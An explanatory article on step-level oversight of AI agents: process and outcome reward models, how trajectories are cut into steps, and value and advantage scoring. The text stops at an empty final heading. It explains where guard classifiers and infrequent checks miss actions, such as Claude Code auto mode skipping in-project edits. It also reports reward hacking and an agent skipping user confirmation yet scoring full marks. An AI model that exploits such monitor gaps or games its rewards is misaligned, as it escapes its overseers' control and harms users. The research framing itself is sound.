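# How the granularity of step-level oversight shapes what AI agents can do

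## What step-level oversight is and where it is used

Step-level oversight means scoring, selecting, approving or blocking individual steps of an AI system's work, rather than judging only the finished result. Researchers first studied it in language models that solve school mathematics line by line. It now also covers agents, language models that act through software tools, sometimes for hundreds of steps on one request. The overseer may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. How finely the oversight divides the work (its granularity) affects what an agent learns to try and whether it takes steps whose benefits come only later. It also affects whether the overseer detects a harmful plan whose parts all look harmless.

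### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model sends it a prompt with the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Since the calls can change files and databases, much of what an agent does may never appear in its final message.

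Take an agent that books flights. A user asks for the cheapest flight from Boston to Seattle on Friday that lands before six, paid with the card on file. The agent

1. looks up the user's profile,
2. searches direct flights (the cheapest costs $320),
3. searches one-stop flights (one costs $210 and lands at five),
4. asks the user to confirm the $210 flight,
5. books it,
6. reports back.

The example is invented, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test environment much like it, an airline desk with 13 tools, six of which write to the database, and 300 flights between 20 US cities. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) classes the profile lookup and the two flight searches as read-only. A mistaken booking costs money, whereas the only harm from a mistaken search is a little lost time.

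A trajectory is the full record of what the agent wrote, did and observed on one task. A step is a piece of the trajectory that the overseer treats as one unit, and the segmentation is the rule for dividing a trajectory into steps. Here each tool call or message to the user counts as a step, but other segmentations are possible. The policy is the model that the overseer trains or guides. It produces the next step from the task and the trajectory so far.

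### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

The simplest judge checks only the end result of a run. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct database, check that the agent told the user the necessary information, and give a reward of 1 or 0. They acknowledge that a run can earn a 1 and still break the rules, for instance by acting without the user's explicit confirmation. In the booking task, an agent that skipped step 4 would get the same score as one that asked the user to confirm.

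Most real tasks have no answer key, but a trained model can supply the score. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole trajectory or its result, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the ORM's score as r = R(p, τ), where p is the task and τ is the trajectory. It defines the PRM's score for step i, given the steps before it, as rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ). For the booking, the ORM returns one score and the PRM returns six.

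Mathematics suited a comparison of the two because written solutions fall into lines and final answers are easy to check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on whether its final answers to grade-school word problems were right and another to imitate human solutions line by line. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% from the outcome-trained model contained at least one wrong step, against 11.4% from the other, though these figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. Using a reward model to choose among 96 sampled solutions lowered this rate for the second model to 4.4% with an ORM and 3.5% with a PRM.

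That last gap is surprisingly small. The ORM learned only from final answers, yet it agreed with human labels of single steps more often (85%) than with labels based on final answers (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warned that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The warning applies to the booking agent, which skips a confirmation and still makes the correct booking.

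A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. A model built from GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were "convincing" failures, which the latest version of the PRM rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The PRM was trained to predict the labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, so steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.41.

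The test used best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. On 500 held-out problems, the PRM's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote among the samples, and the PRM's lead grew with N.

The two reward models had learned from different data, which makes them hard to compare. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. Models trained on step labels still did better, even when the outcome labels came from the same large PRM. Lightman and colleagues attributed the weaker 2022 result to its smaller number of step labels. Their experiment is good evidence about choosing among finished solutions. However, they never trained the solution-writing model against the PRM's scores, and they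 said nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Later work tested whether the advantage carries over to training and to agents.

### Value and advantage

Lightman's labellers marked whether a step was right. An overseer can also measure how much a step helped, using two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value of a point in a trajectory is the chance of final success if a given policy continues from there. The advantage of a step, also called its progress, is the change in value it causes.

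Suppose the booking agent has just finished the direct-flight search. If it is restarted ten times from that point, and four runs end with the $210 flight and six with the $320 one, the value there is 0.4. If nine out of ten runs succeed when restarted just after the one-stop search, the value has risen to 0.9, so the advantage of that search is +0.5. If the agent had instead bought the $320 ticket, with no way to cancel it, the value would have dropped to 0 and the advantage would have been −0.4.

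The profile lookup in step 1 is correct and necessary for the booking, but its advantage could still be zero, because the policy would have made the lookup anyway and the chance of success was 0.4 both before and after it. Both quantities depend on the policy in the definition. For an agent that always checks one-stop flights, the value after step 2 would already be near 0.9, and the search would add almost nothing. The advantages over a whole trajectory add up to the final result minus the starting value, which here is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

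### Three uses of a step judgement

Developers can use step scores as rewards in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its actions and adjusts it so that actions that earned more reward than expected become more likely. If a twenty-step task has only a single reward at the end, that reward doesn't directly show which step ruined the task. Step rewards address this problem, which is known as credit assignment.

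*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) trains agents that operate websites through screenshots and clicks. The agent first browses live sites, and the system stores the situations it encounters. For each stored situation, the policy then proposes several next actions without executing them. A PRM receives the instruction, the past actions, the proposed action and a screenshot with the click target marked, and outputs yes or no. The update compares each output with the average for its group and favours the actions above that average. The literature also calls this difference an "advantage", though it compares actions proposed for the same situation and does not measure a change in value. In a controlled comparison on one benchmark, the untrained agent succeeded on 27.5% of tasks. Training with rewards for matching a reference action raised this to 34.7%, and training with PRM rewards raised it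 to between 36.6% and 36.8%.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also reports higher accuracy for data-analysis agents with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards, the policy's choices narrowed and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but neither happened with step rewards.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, however, tried PRMs early on and gave them up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step reward leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward for behaviour its designer did not want. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs often beat ORMs at selection but are less clearly beneficial in reinforcement learning.

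*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition under which step rewards are harmless. Maximising their total produces the best final outcome only if, at every point, the actions that rank highest by step reward also rank highest by outcome. A tie in step rewards can violate this condition. If booking the $320 ticket and searching further earn the same step reward, a policy can collect full reward and buy the wrong ticket.

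The second use is selection. The system samples several candidates and keeps the one with the best score, without changing the policy. Lightman and colleagues chose among complete solutions. An agent can rarely do that, because trying five complete bookings to keep the best, for example, would mean buying five tickets. But it can generate five candidate next steps and carry out only one. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs for this purpose on tool-using agents. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field moved from reranking finished answers to guiding the search while it runs.

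Finer selection can increase errors. When Uesato and colleagues reranked after every generated step in early experiments, final-answer error was 1–2% higher than when they reranked whole solutions.

He and colleagues argue that training tolerates a noisy judge because each update averages over many judgements, whereas in selection one wrong preference decides what the agent does. They compared a strict judge, which approved about half of the proposed actions, with a lenient one, which approved over 70%, and the two produced almost equally good agents. This supports their argument for differences in strictness, which largely cancel out when scores are compared within each group. It is weaker evidence about a consistent error that the policy can learn to exploit, which is what the DeepSeek developers feared.

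A third use of step-level judgements, separate from training and ranking, is to decide whether an action may run. A separate model that makes this decision is called a guard model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. A classifier examines each action before it runs, and if it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent can try again after an action is wrongly blocked, but it may be unable to undo one that was wrongly allowed.

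### Four settings behind the word "granularity"

"Fine-grained" oversight can mean four different things. Suppose a judge scores each step of the booking separately, runs after every step, and reads the whole trajectory so far, and training credits each step with all the rewards that follow. Any one of these can change without changing the other three.

| Setting | The change | Effect on the booking |
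|---|---|---|
| Size of the unit judged | After every step, the judge rates the last three steps as one block | At step 5 it rates search, confirmation and purchase together |
| How often the system calls the judge | One call every three steps (a verification interval of g = 3) | The judge scores steps 3 and 6, and the purchase in step 5 goes through unexamined |
| How much history the judge reads | It receives the current step only | The purchase looks valid, but the judge cannot tell whether the user agreed to it |
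| How far ahead the optimisation looks | Training credits each step with its own reward only (myopic optimisation) | If searches earn 0 and a correct purchase earns 1, the one-stop search gets no credit for the cheaper ticket |

The fourth setting, the optimisation horizon, applies only in training. A check before an action has only the other three settings, which are the unit, the frequency and the view of the history.

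The size of the unit under review may matter for human overseers too. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The comparison is loose, because people turn down plans for reasons of taste and most single-action requests are routine.

The label "step-level" doesn't show how a published system combines these settings. He et al. judge every proposed action and count only that action's own reward, which is the shortest possible horizon. But their PRM scores actions by whether they are useful for the task, so the score includes some foresight. In Claude Code's auto mode, a chain of commands counts as one action, and file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations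 or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file could influence the classifier's decisions. As a result, when the agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up.

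## How a trajectory is cut into steps

The survey by Liu and colleagues defines a PRM's score for a step as if the steps were already there. In practice somebody has to choose where one step ends and the next begins. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, make this choice part of the definition. For them a trajectory y is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and a PRM is a function that turns y into a list of pairs:

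f(y) = ((s₀, r₀), (s₁, r₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ))

Here s₀ to sₙ are the consecutive pieces that make up y, and each r is the reward for the piece it is paired with. An ORM is the trivial case with a single piece, f(y) = ((y, r)). Two PRMs that cut a trajectory at different points are therefore different functions, even if they give the same score to every piece they share.

Sullivan and Koller use the definition to find a PRM inside a popular training method that seems to have none. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, scores only their outcomes and favours the responses that beat the group's average. Under mild assumptions, this is mathematically the same as training with a PRM whose steps are the stretches of text that several responses share. In their toy example, three of six responses begin with the tokens JKL, and two of those three continue with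 NQ before they diverge. The response JKLNQST has the steps JKL, NQ and ST. Each step's reward is the average outcome of all the responses that are identical up to the end of that step. Because the boundaries fall where the sampled responses diverge, the same response could have different steps in a different group. If no two responses share an opening, the hidden PRM is equivalent to an ORM.

A single score for a whole trajectory can hide which steps were right and which were wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 solutions written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% were right. One score per solution rewards the wrong steps in the first group and penalises the right ones in the second. Both percentages depend on how the researchers divided the solutions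 into steps, and a coarser division would probably change them.

### Line breaks, markers and fixed lengths

The most common rule is to start a new step at every line break, which a program can apply to any text by searching for a few characters. *ConfSpec* (2026), for instance, defines a step as a span of text that ends in a double line break. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, also split text at newlines and sentence endings, because the rule is simple and the earlier method they wanted to compare with used it.

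Line breaks show how a model lays out its text, which may have little to do with where it made a choice. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the points in mathematical solutions where a model was least confident about its next token. Only 2.7% of those points were line breaks.

Developers can instead train the model to mark its own steps, for example by writing "Step 1:" and "Step 2:". This makes the boundaries easy to find as long as the model keeps to the format, but Yoon and colleagues point out that it requires an extra round of training on formatted examples, which some recent pipelines (including theirs) leave out. Models also don't always keep to the format. *LeTS* (2025), which trains a model to alternate between reasoning and searching for documents, gives no step rewards to malformed outputs because its developers could not divide them reliably.

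Line breaks and markers have another weakness in training. The policy writes them itself, so it can change its number of steps to increase its reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that one model ended up writing a single enormous step.

Cutting after a fixed number of tokens, such as 30 or 600, avoids that problem and works on any text. The developer chooses the step length and so controls how much scoring is needed. However, the boundaries don't depend on content, so they can land in the middle of a calculation. If the steps are short, many will also contain only predictable text, and scoring them is wasted effort.

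### Cutting where the model is unsure

AdaptiveStep, a method from Liu, Lu and colleagues, ends a step at each token to which the model gave a probability below a set threshold, chosen so that about 2% of tokens fall below it. The idea is that a low probability marks a real decision. Tokens in mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the text but 21% of the low-probability tokens. In programs, 80% of the low-probability tokens were in comments, which made up only 19% of all tokens, and most of those comments contained plans for the lines that followed. The rule divided programs into 5.7 steps on average, fewer than their average of 14.4 lines.

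The 2% is somewhat arbitrary. Liu, Lu and colleagues took it from an estimate of how much human thinking is deep thinking, and nothing about language models suggests that figure. A related rule cuts where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens (high entropy). *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried this rule, but the steps came out too short and it had to impose a minimum length. It preferred to cut at double line breaks, which keeps paragraphs whole.

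A published example shows how differently the rules can divide the same solution. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prints a small model's attempt at a word problem in which Gloria sells 20 cypresses at $100 each, 600 pines at $200 and 24 maples at $300 to pay for a cabin. On separate lines, the model multiplies 20 by $100 for the cypresses, 600 by $300 for the maples and 24 by $200 for the pines. It has swapped the numbers of maples and pines. It then adds up the values, does a subtraction and gives its answer. The table applies three rules to this solution. The fixed-length cut is an added illustration and counts words instead of tokens.

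| Rule | Where the boundaries fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | After each line | One step for each kind of tree, then the total, the subtraction and the answer |
| Fixed length (every twelve words) | Just before the cypress multiplication, then midway through the sentence about maples | The cypress multiplication shares a step with half a sentence about maples |
| Low confidence (after a set number of tokens with a probability below 0.9) | One inside the cypress sentence, one directly before the "600" in the maple line, none inside the pine line | The wrong number of maples starts a new step |

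The model's prediction of the 6 in "600" was uncertain, and a 2 in its place could have led to the correct 24. In the pine line, every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Guo and colleagues conclude that treating this line as a separate step wastes effort, because the chance of success hardly changes between its start and its end.

But the pine line is also wrong, because Gloria has 600 pines. The model had already wrongly assigned that number to the maples, and it then repeated the mix-up with full confidence. So a confidence rule finds the places where the solution could have gone differently, and a person marking errors would sometimes choose others.

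### Re-segmentation by meaning

Newer reasoning models write thousands of tokens per problem and often go back to correct themselves. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wanted a PRM that could recognise a good correction after a mistake. Earlier training data usually stopped at the first wrong step, so it contained no such corrections. Recognising corrections depends heavily on where the step boundaries fall. A step that contains both an error and its correction can't be labelled simply right or wrong. If a correction is spread over ten short paragraphs, several of them mean little when read alone.

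Yang and colleagues found that splitting solutions at double line breaks broke up connected reasoning and produced so many steps that labelling became expensive. They took about 2,000 long solutions from public datasets, replaced every line break with a space and had a language model divide the text again. The model had to merge closely related steps, keep each one a distinct unit of reasoning, and limit the number and length of the steps. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result so that it would mark these boundaries as it wrote its own solutions.

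The resulting steps are large, and their size varies with the problem. Solutions to grade-school problems averaged 2,339 tokens in 6.9 steps, or about 340 tokens per step. Solutions to problems from AIME, a hard high-school math competition, averaged 12,908 tokens in 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step, so a per-step score covers about 50% more text on AIME than on the grade-school problems.

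The PRM trained on steps divided by meaning chose a correct solution for 81.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when given 64 solutions to each problem. The next best PRM scored 77.8%. But the rival PRMs also had different training data and labels, so dividing steps by meaning may have contributed little to the improvement.

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues changed only the rule for dividing the solutions to be scored. They divided another model's solutions either at double line breaks or at words that signal reflection, merging short pieces in the second case. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 50.0% of the AIME problems with line breaks and 53.3% with reflection words, a difference of one problem out of the 30 in the 2024 competition. For the three rival PRMs, results under the two rules differed by at most one problem, and neither rule was consistently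 better. The test gives no reason to prefer either rule, but it shows that a PRM trained on carefully divided text can still work on crudely divided text.

Dividing a trajectory by meaning requires a capable language model to propose the boundaries, and there is no answer key to check them against.

### Turns and tool calls

Tool calls are a natural place to divide an agent's trajectory, because the program that runs the tools has to detect each call anyway and can record a step when it does. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence, treats a piece of reasoning and the action that follows it as one step. The action also determines how a judge scores the step. The judge checks how well a search acquires evidence and how well a final answer assesses it. Once the model has retrieved evidence, the judge also checks how well its steps appraise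 and apply that evidence.

These boundaries are exact, but the steps can vary widely in size. One call may look up a profile while another runs a script that changes a hundred files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a whole chain of commands counts as one action, while elsewhere an agent may need five calls to do what a user would regard as one thing. A call and the reasoning before it, however long, get a single score. Choosing a unit also doesn't determine how many steps pass between checks (the verification interval), and a unit that suits training may not suit a safety check.

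### Segment Policy Optimization

Guo and colleagues tested several cutting rules and segment lengths within one training method, which makes their study unusually informative. The method scores each segment by its advantage, without a judge that reads the steps, and estimates the value at every boundary with restarts, as in the booking example. In the main experiments each boundary requires nine extra runs, so the number of segments largely determines how much computation the method needs. The estimates are rough, because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome can be as high as 0.25, which gives an average over nine runs a standard error of up to √(0.25/9), or about 0.17. Guo and colleagues still found that even four or nine runs were enough for effective training.

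One of the two cutting methods is adaptive and is used for short solutions. It first finds every "cutpoint", a token with a probability below 0.9, then places the boundaries to minimise the sum of the squared numbers of cutpoints in the segments. This spreads the cutpoints as evenly as possible. With 15 cutpoints and three segments, a 5–5–5 split gives 25 + 25 + 25 = 75, whereas a 13–1–1 split gives 171. Since the value is most likely to change at cutpoints, this method keeps any one segment from containing too many possible changes, and it uses no runs on stretches where the value is unlikely to change.

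The method for long solutions cuts at fixed token counts. A segment of 600 tokens will almost always contain some uncertain ones, so there is less to gain from looking for them. Equal lengths also allow values to be estimated with less computation. The policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 full solutions. A segment's value is the average over the branches that grow from it, and its advantage is that value minus the average of its siblings. Unlike the restarts in the first method, all these runs can also serve as training examples.

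To compare segment lengths, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five. Segments of 100 did much worse, and at that length most short solutions would presumably form a single segment. They infer that cutting down to single tokens would add little, which is plausible, though two cutpoints can still span a fair number of tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they switched from segments of ten cutpoints to segments of five partway through training, and accuracy kept rising. They take this as a sign that finer segments help, but accuracy might have kept rising without the switch.

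Guo and colleagues also compared the cutting rules on GSM8K. Cutpoint segments beat both line breaks and fixed lengths, even though they used the fewest extra runs. The final accuracy was 56.7%, against 45.7% for GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same credit. This 11-point gap overstates the benefit of segments, because the method also applies the advantage only to the cutpoints in each segment. They tested this component separately.

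| Training method | Credit to all tokens | Credit to low-probability tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (one score per solution) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Cutpoint segments | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segments add 9.3 points when all tokens receive credit, but only 3.1 when both methods concentrate on tokens where the model is uncertain. Training mainly on these tokens therefore gives most of the improvement without cutting the solution into segments.

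On longer problems, the benefit depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with their fixed-length method and tested it on MATH500. It solved 73.6% of the problems within a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO, and 82.8% compared with 75.2% within 4,000. With 32,000 tokens, the two scored almost the same, at 84.8% and 84.0%, so the method seems to have made few additional problems solvable. Guo and colleagues suggest that more precise credit taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

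### Does a step need a definition?

All these rules are conventions, and none follows from an account of what a step of reasoning is. The difficulty of defining a step was one reason DeepSeek's developers gave up PRMs, along with reward hacking. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they also kept learned outcome models out of the training on reasoning tasks, because of reward hacking and because retraining such models takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model they trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, so step rewards were not necessary for large gains in mathematics.

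Reward hacking and the cost of retraining have nothing to do with segmentation, and a perfect definition of a step would remove neither.

In reply to the remaining objection, Guo and colleagues write that a segment can be useful "without requiring semantic completeness". Their results support this, since some of their best segments begin in the middle of a sentence. Their method can score such segments because each score is the difference between two measurements of the chance of success, which can be made at any point in a text. It also has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit, but it does need a final answer that a program can check and a policy that sometimes gets it right.

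Liu, Lu and colleagues provide some support from learned PRMs. They had PRMs choose the best of 64 solutions to grade-school problems, scoring each solution either at low-confidence points or at five random positions. One of their AdaptiveStep PRMs chose correctly 90.5% of the time with the low-confidence points and 90.2% with the random ones. The other did better with random positions, at 87.0% against 85.8%. Two older PRMs, built for line breaks, lost 0.3 and 1.0 points when scoring at random positions. The training labels of the AdaptiveStep PRMs recorded whether any of eight restarts from a given point reached a correct answer, so these PRMs too were estimating the prospects of success from a point in the text. But a judge that has to decide whether a step is correct, or whether a search was sensible, needs a complete thought to read.

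In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle, and none of the step-reward methods they tried gave a useful training signal for any model on either kind. One kind asks for the price of a restaurant dish, given a chain of statements comparing prices, and the other asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. About half of the puzzles have no valid solution, which the model should recognise. The researchers cut the reasoning at sentence ends, at line breaks and at explicit step tags. They scored the steps with a language model as judge, by matching intermediate values against the known ones, and with rules based on entropy. They also tried different ways of combining step rewards with outcome rewards.

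Steps were unusually easy to define in the price puzzles, because the instructions told the model to work out one dish's price per step and the correct prices were known. The failure is therefore hard to blame on vague boundaries. Liu, Dhole and colleagues blame the scoring, which they found very difficult to design and had to change for each kind of puzzle. The short appendix describing these attempts gives no figures, so it is impossible to say how close any of them came to working.

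Rewarding outcomes alone also failed on the price puzzles, where GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised overall accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model, so the models seem to have lacked successful attempts to learn from. The researchers do not list value estimates from restarts among the scores they tried, so the reply by Guo and colleagues remains untested here. Those estimates would probably have done no better, because the models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price puzzles before training. Restarts would have returned a value of zero at nearly every boundary, wherever the trajectory was cut.

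## What the score of a single step measures

A step score can record whether the step is correct, for example whether a calculation has no mistakes or a tool call has valid arguments. It can also estimate the value after the step (the chance of success from there) or the step's advantage (the change in that chance). The term "process reward model" (PRM) covers all three. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for a model of correctness and builds its labels from the position of the first wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses it for a model of value trained on the results of restarts.

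### Three steps on which the scores disagree

Models often begin by restating the question. The restatement is correct but does not change the chance of success, so its advantage is zero. The value after it is still high on an easy problem and low on a hard one.

A wrong step can lead to a discovery. Suppose a model writes down a false formula, tests it on a small case, and uses the failure to find the right one. If the model succeeds in 20% of restarts from just before the false formula and 50% of restarts from just after it, the false formula helped. The same formula would lower the chance of success for a model that never tests its formulas.

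A search that finds nothing can still rule something out. Suppose one of four files contains a fault, and an agent opens one of the files and finds it clean. If the agent now has to name the faulty file, its chance of guessing right has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. If instead it may open two files in total and succeeds only by opening the faulty one, its chance has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Step (invented numbers) | Correct? | Value after the step | Advantage |
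|---|---|---|---|
| Restated question | Yes | Same as before | 0 |
| False formula that the model then tests | No | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Clean file, then a guess | Yes | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| Clean file, with one more file to open | Yes | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The −0.17 reflects bad luck. The agent had no reason to prefer another file, and opening this one has an advantage of zero when averaged over the four places where the fault could be. But the restarts all use the same copy of the task, in which the fault is somewhere else, so the bad luck lowers the step's estimated advantage.

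Developers who want exploration can reward it directly. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a language model rates each action of a research agent twice, once for covering new ground and once for its contribution, and the action's score is the average of the two ratings. Under this scheme, opening a clean file for the first time could earn a good exploration rating regardless of its effect on the chance of success.

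Value and advantage both depend on the check at the end of the task. If that check misses a skipped confirmation, as in the booking example, skipping it doesn't lower either score and may even raise them, because the user can no longer say no. A judge of correctness can still mark the step as wrong if its instructions include the rule that the agent must ask for confirmation.

### Labels that mix correctness and value

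Human labels of correctness are expensive, so many developers train their PRMs on labels from restarts. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that a PRM trained this way predicts success, although it is meant to measure correctness. Correctness and success differ whenever the model that completes the solutions is imperfect, which *SCAN* (2025) identifies as the main source of noise in such labels. A weak model can fail after a correct step, and a strong one can fix a wrong step and still reach the answer.

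A common labelling rule widens the gap by giving a step the label 1 if any of its restarts succeeds. With 16 restarts, a step from which the policy succeeds 10% of the time would get a 1 about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that the scores of leading PRMs, read as chances of success, are often too high. Such scores can still rank candidates correctly, but the error matters when a system uses the score itself, for example to decide how many more solutions to sample.

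The human labels in CUAStepBench, a test set for judges of computer-using agents, account for consequences differently. According to *SeekJudge* (2026), a step is labeled an error only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. The clean file would pass, and so might the false formula. But applying this rule requires seeing the rest of the trajectory, so an overseer who has to approve an action before it runs can only predict whether it will prove to be an error.

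### Ranking by value and by progress

The best-known argument for advantage comes from Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. At the time, PRMs trained on automatic labels improved on ORMs by only 1–2% when developers used them as training rewards. Setlur and colleagues suspected that these PRMs measured the wrong thing. They call the problem and the steps so far the state s, and the next step a. For a policy π:

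- Qπ(s, a) is the probability that π reaches a correct answer after step a in state s.
- Vπ(s) is the average of Qπ(s, a) over the steps that π might take in s.
- Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) is the advantage.

In written reasoning, a step only adds text to the solution, so the value of the state after a step equals the Q of that step. The advantage of a step is therefore its Q minus the Q of the previous step.

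The paper's example uses beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps a fixed number of the best. Here it keeps two, and the policy proposes three next steps for each. Ranking the six steps by Q keeps one that lowers the first solution's chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises the second's by 0.20, and the second solution disappears from the search.

Suppose the two solutions start at 0.60 and 0.30. The best two steps from the first lead to 0.62 and 0.55, and the best step from the second leads to 0.50. If the beam has room for two steps, ranking by Q keeps those at 0.62 and 0.55, both from the first solution. Setlur and colleagues instead rank by Q + αA, where α sets the weight of progress. With α = 1, the three steps score 0.64, 0.50 and 0.70, so the beam keeps one step from each solution.

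This isn't obviously better. If the policy now had to finish alone, the step at 0.55 would be a better choice than the one at 0.50, since Q is the policy's chance of succeeding from that step. The argument for the step at 0.50 is that the search continues, and two continuations of the same opening may well fail for the same reason. Keeping a second opening protects against that. Setlur and colleagues accept that ranking by Q does no harm on some problems, particularly when the beam size is unlimited.

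The example also depends on comparing steps from different states. When all the candidates start from the same state, V is the same for each, so subtracting it cannot change their order. For example, a live agent that proposes five next actions and carries out one will pick the same action whether it ranks them by value or advantage under its own policy.

### Choosing a prover

Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a second policy μ, which they call the prover. The training reward for a step is Qπ(s, a) + αAμ(s, a), where Qπ reflects the outcome for the policy being trained and Aμ is the progress measured under the prover.

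One reason to use a separate prover is that standard reinforcement learning already compares each action with the policy's average, so adding the policy's own advantage would make the update larger without changing its direction. The other is that a poor policy has almost no chance of success from any state, so its advantages are close to zero and uninformative.

A very weak prover has the same defect, since it fails both before and after a good step. A very strong prover succeeds from nearly everywhere, including after a useless step or a mistake it can repair, and its advantages are again close to zero. Setlur and colleagues show the effect with "Best-of-K" provers, which make K attempts and succeed if one of them does. If the policy succeeds with probability q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Take two steps after which the policy would succeed 10% and 20% of the time:

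| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

If the reward is a strong prover's value instead of its advantage, restating the question earns a high score, because the prover can still solve the problem afterward. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies with this reward, the policies learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

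A prover is useful only if its advantages differ enough between the steps the policy is likely to take and don't rank those steps in nearly the opposite order from the policy's own advantages. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than the policy. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a policy has to produce a hidden sequence of numbers. A prover of medium strength brought a mediocre policy to 100% accuracy within 350 training rounds, about ten times as efficiently as outcome rewards, but provers that were too weak or too strong hardly helped.

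This seems at first to contradict a result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025). *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantage under any policy is a valid step reward, meaning that behaviour that maximises it also maximises the true reward. The proof uses a known identity. If J is a policy's expected total reward, then J(π) − J(μ) equals the expected sum of μ's advantages over a trajectory produced by π. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, raising the sum raises J(π) by the same amount. Q has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a task in which the policy that maximises the sum of Q falls short of the best policy by at least 1/3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

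The two results concern different questions. A very strong prover doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it gives almost no indication of which steps to prefer while the agent is learning that behaviour. Errors in the estimated advantages make this worse, because when the true advantages are close to zero, a small error is enough to hide them. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues also weakens as these errors grow.

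### Results in search and training

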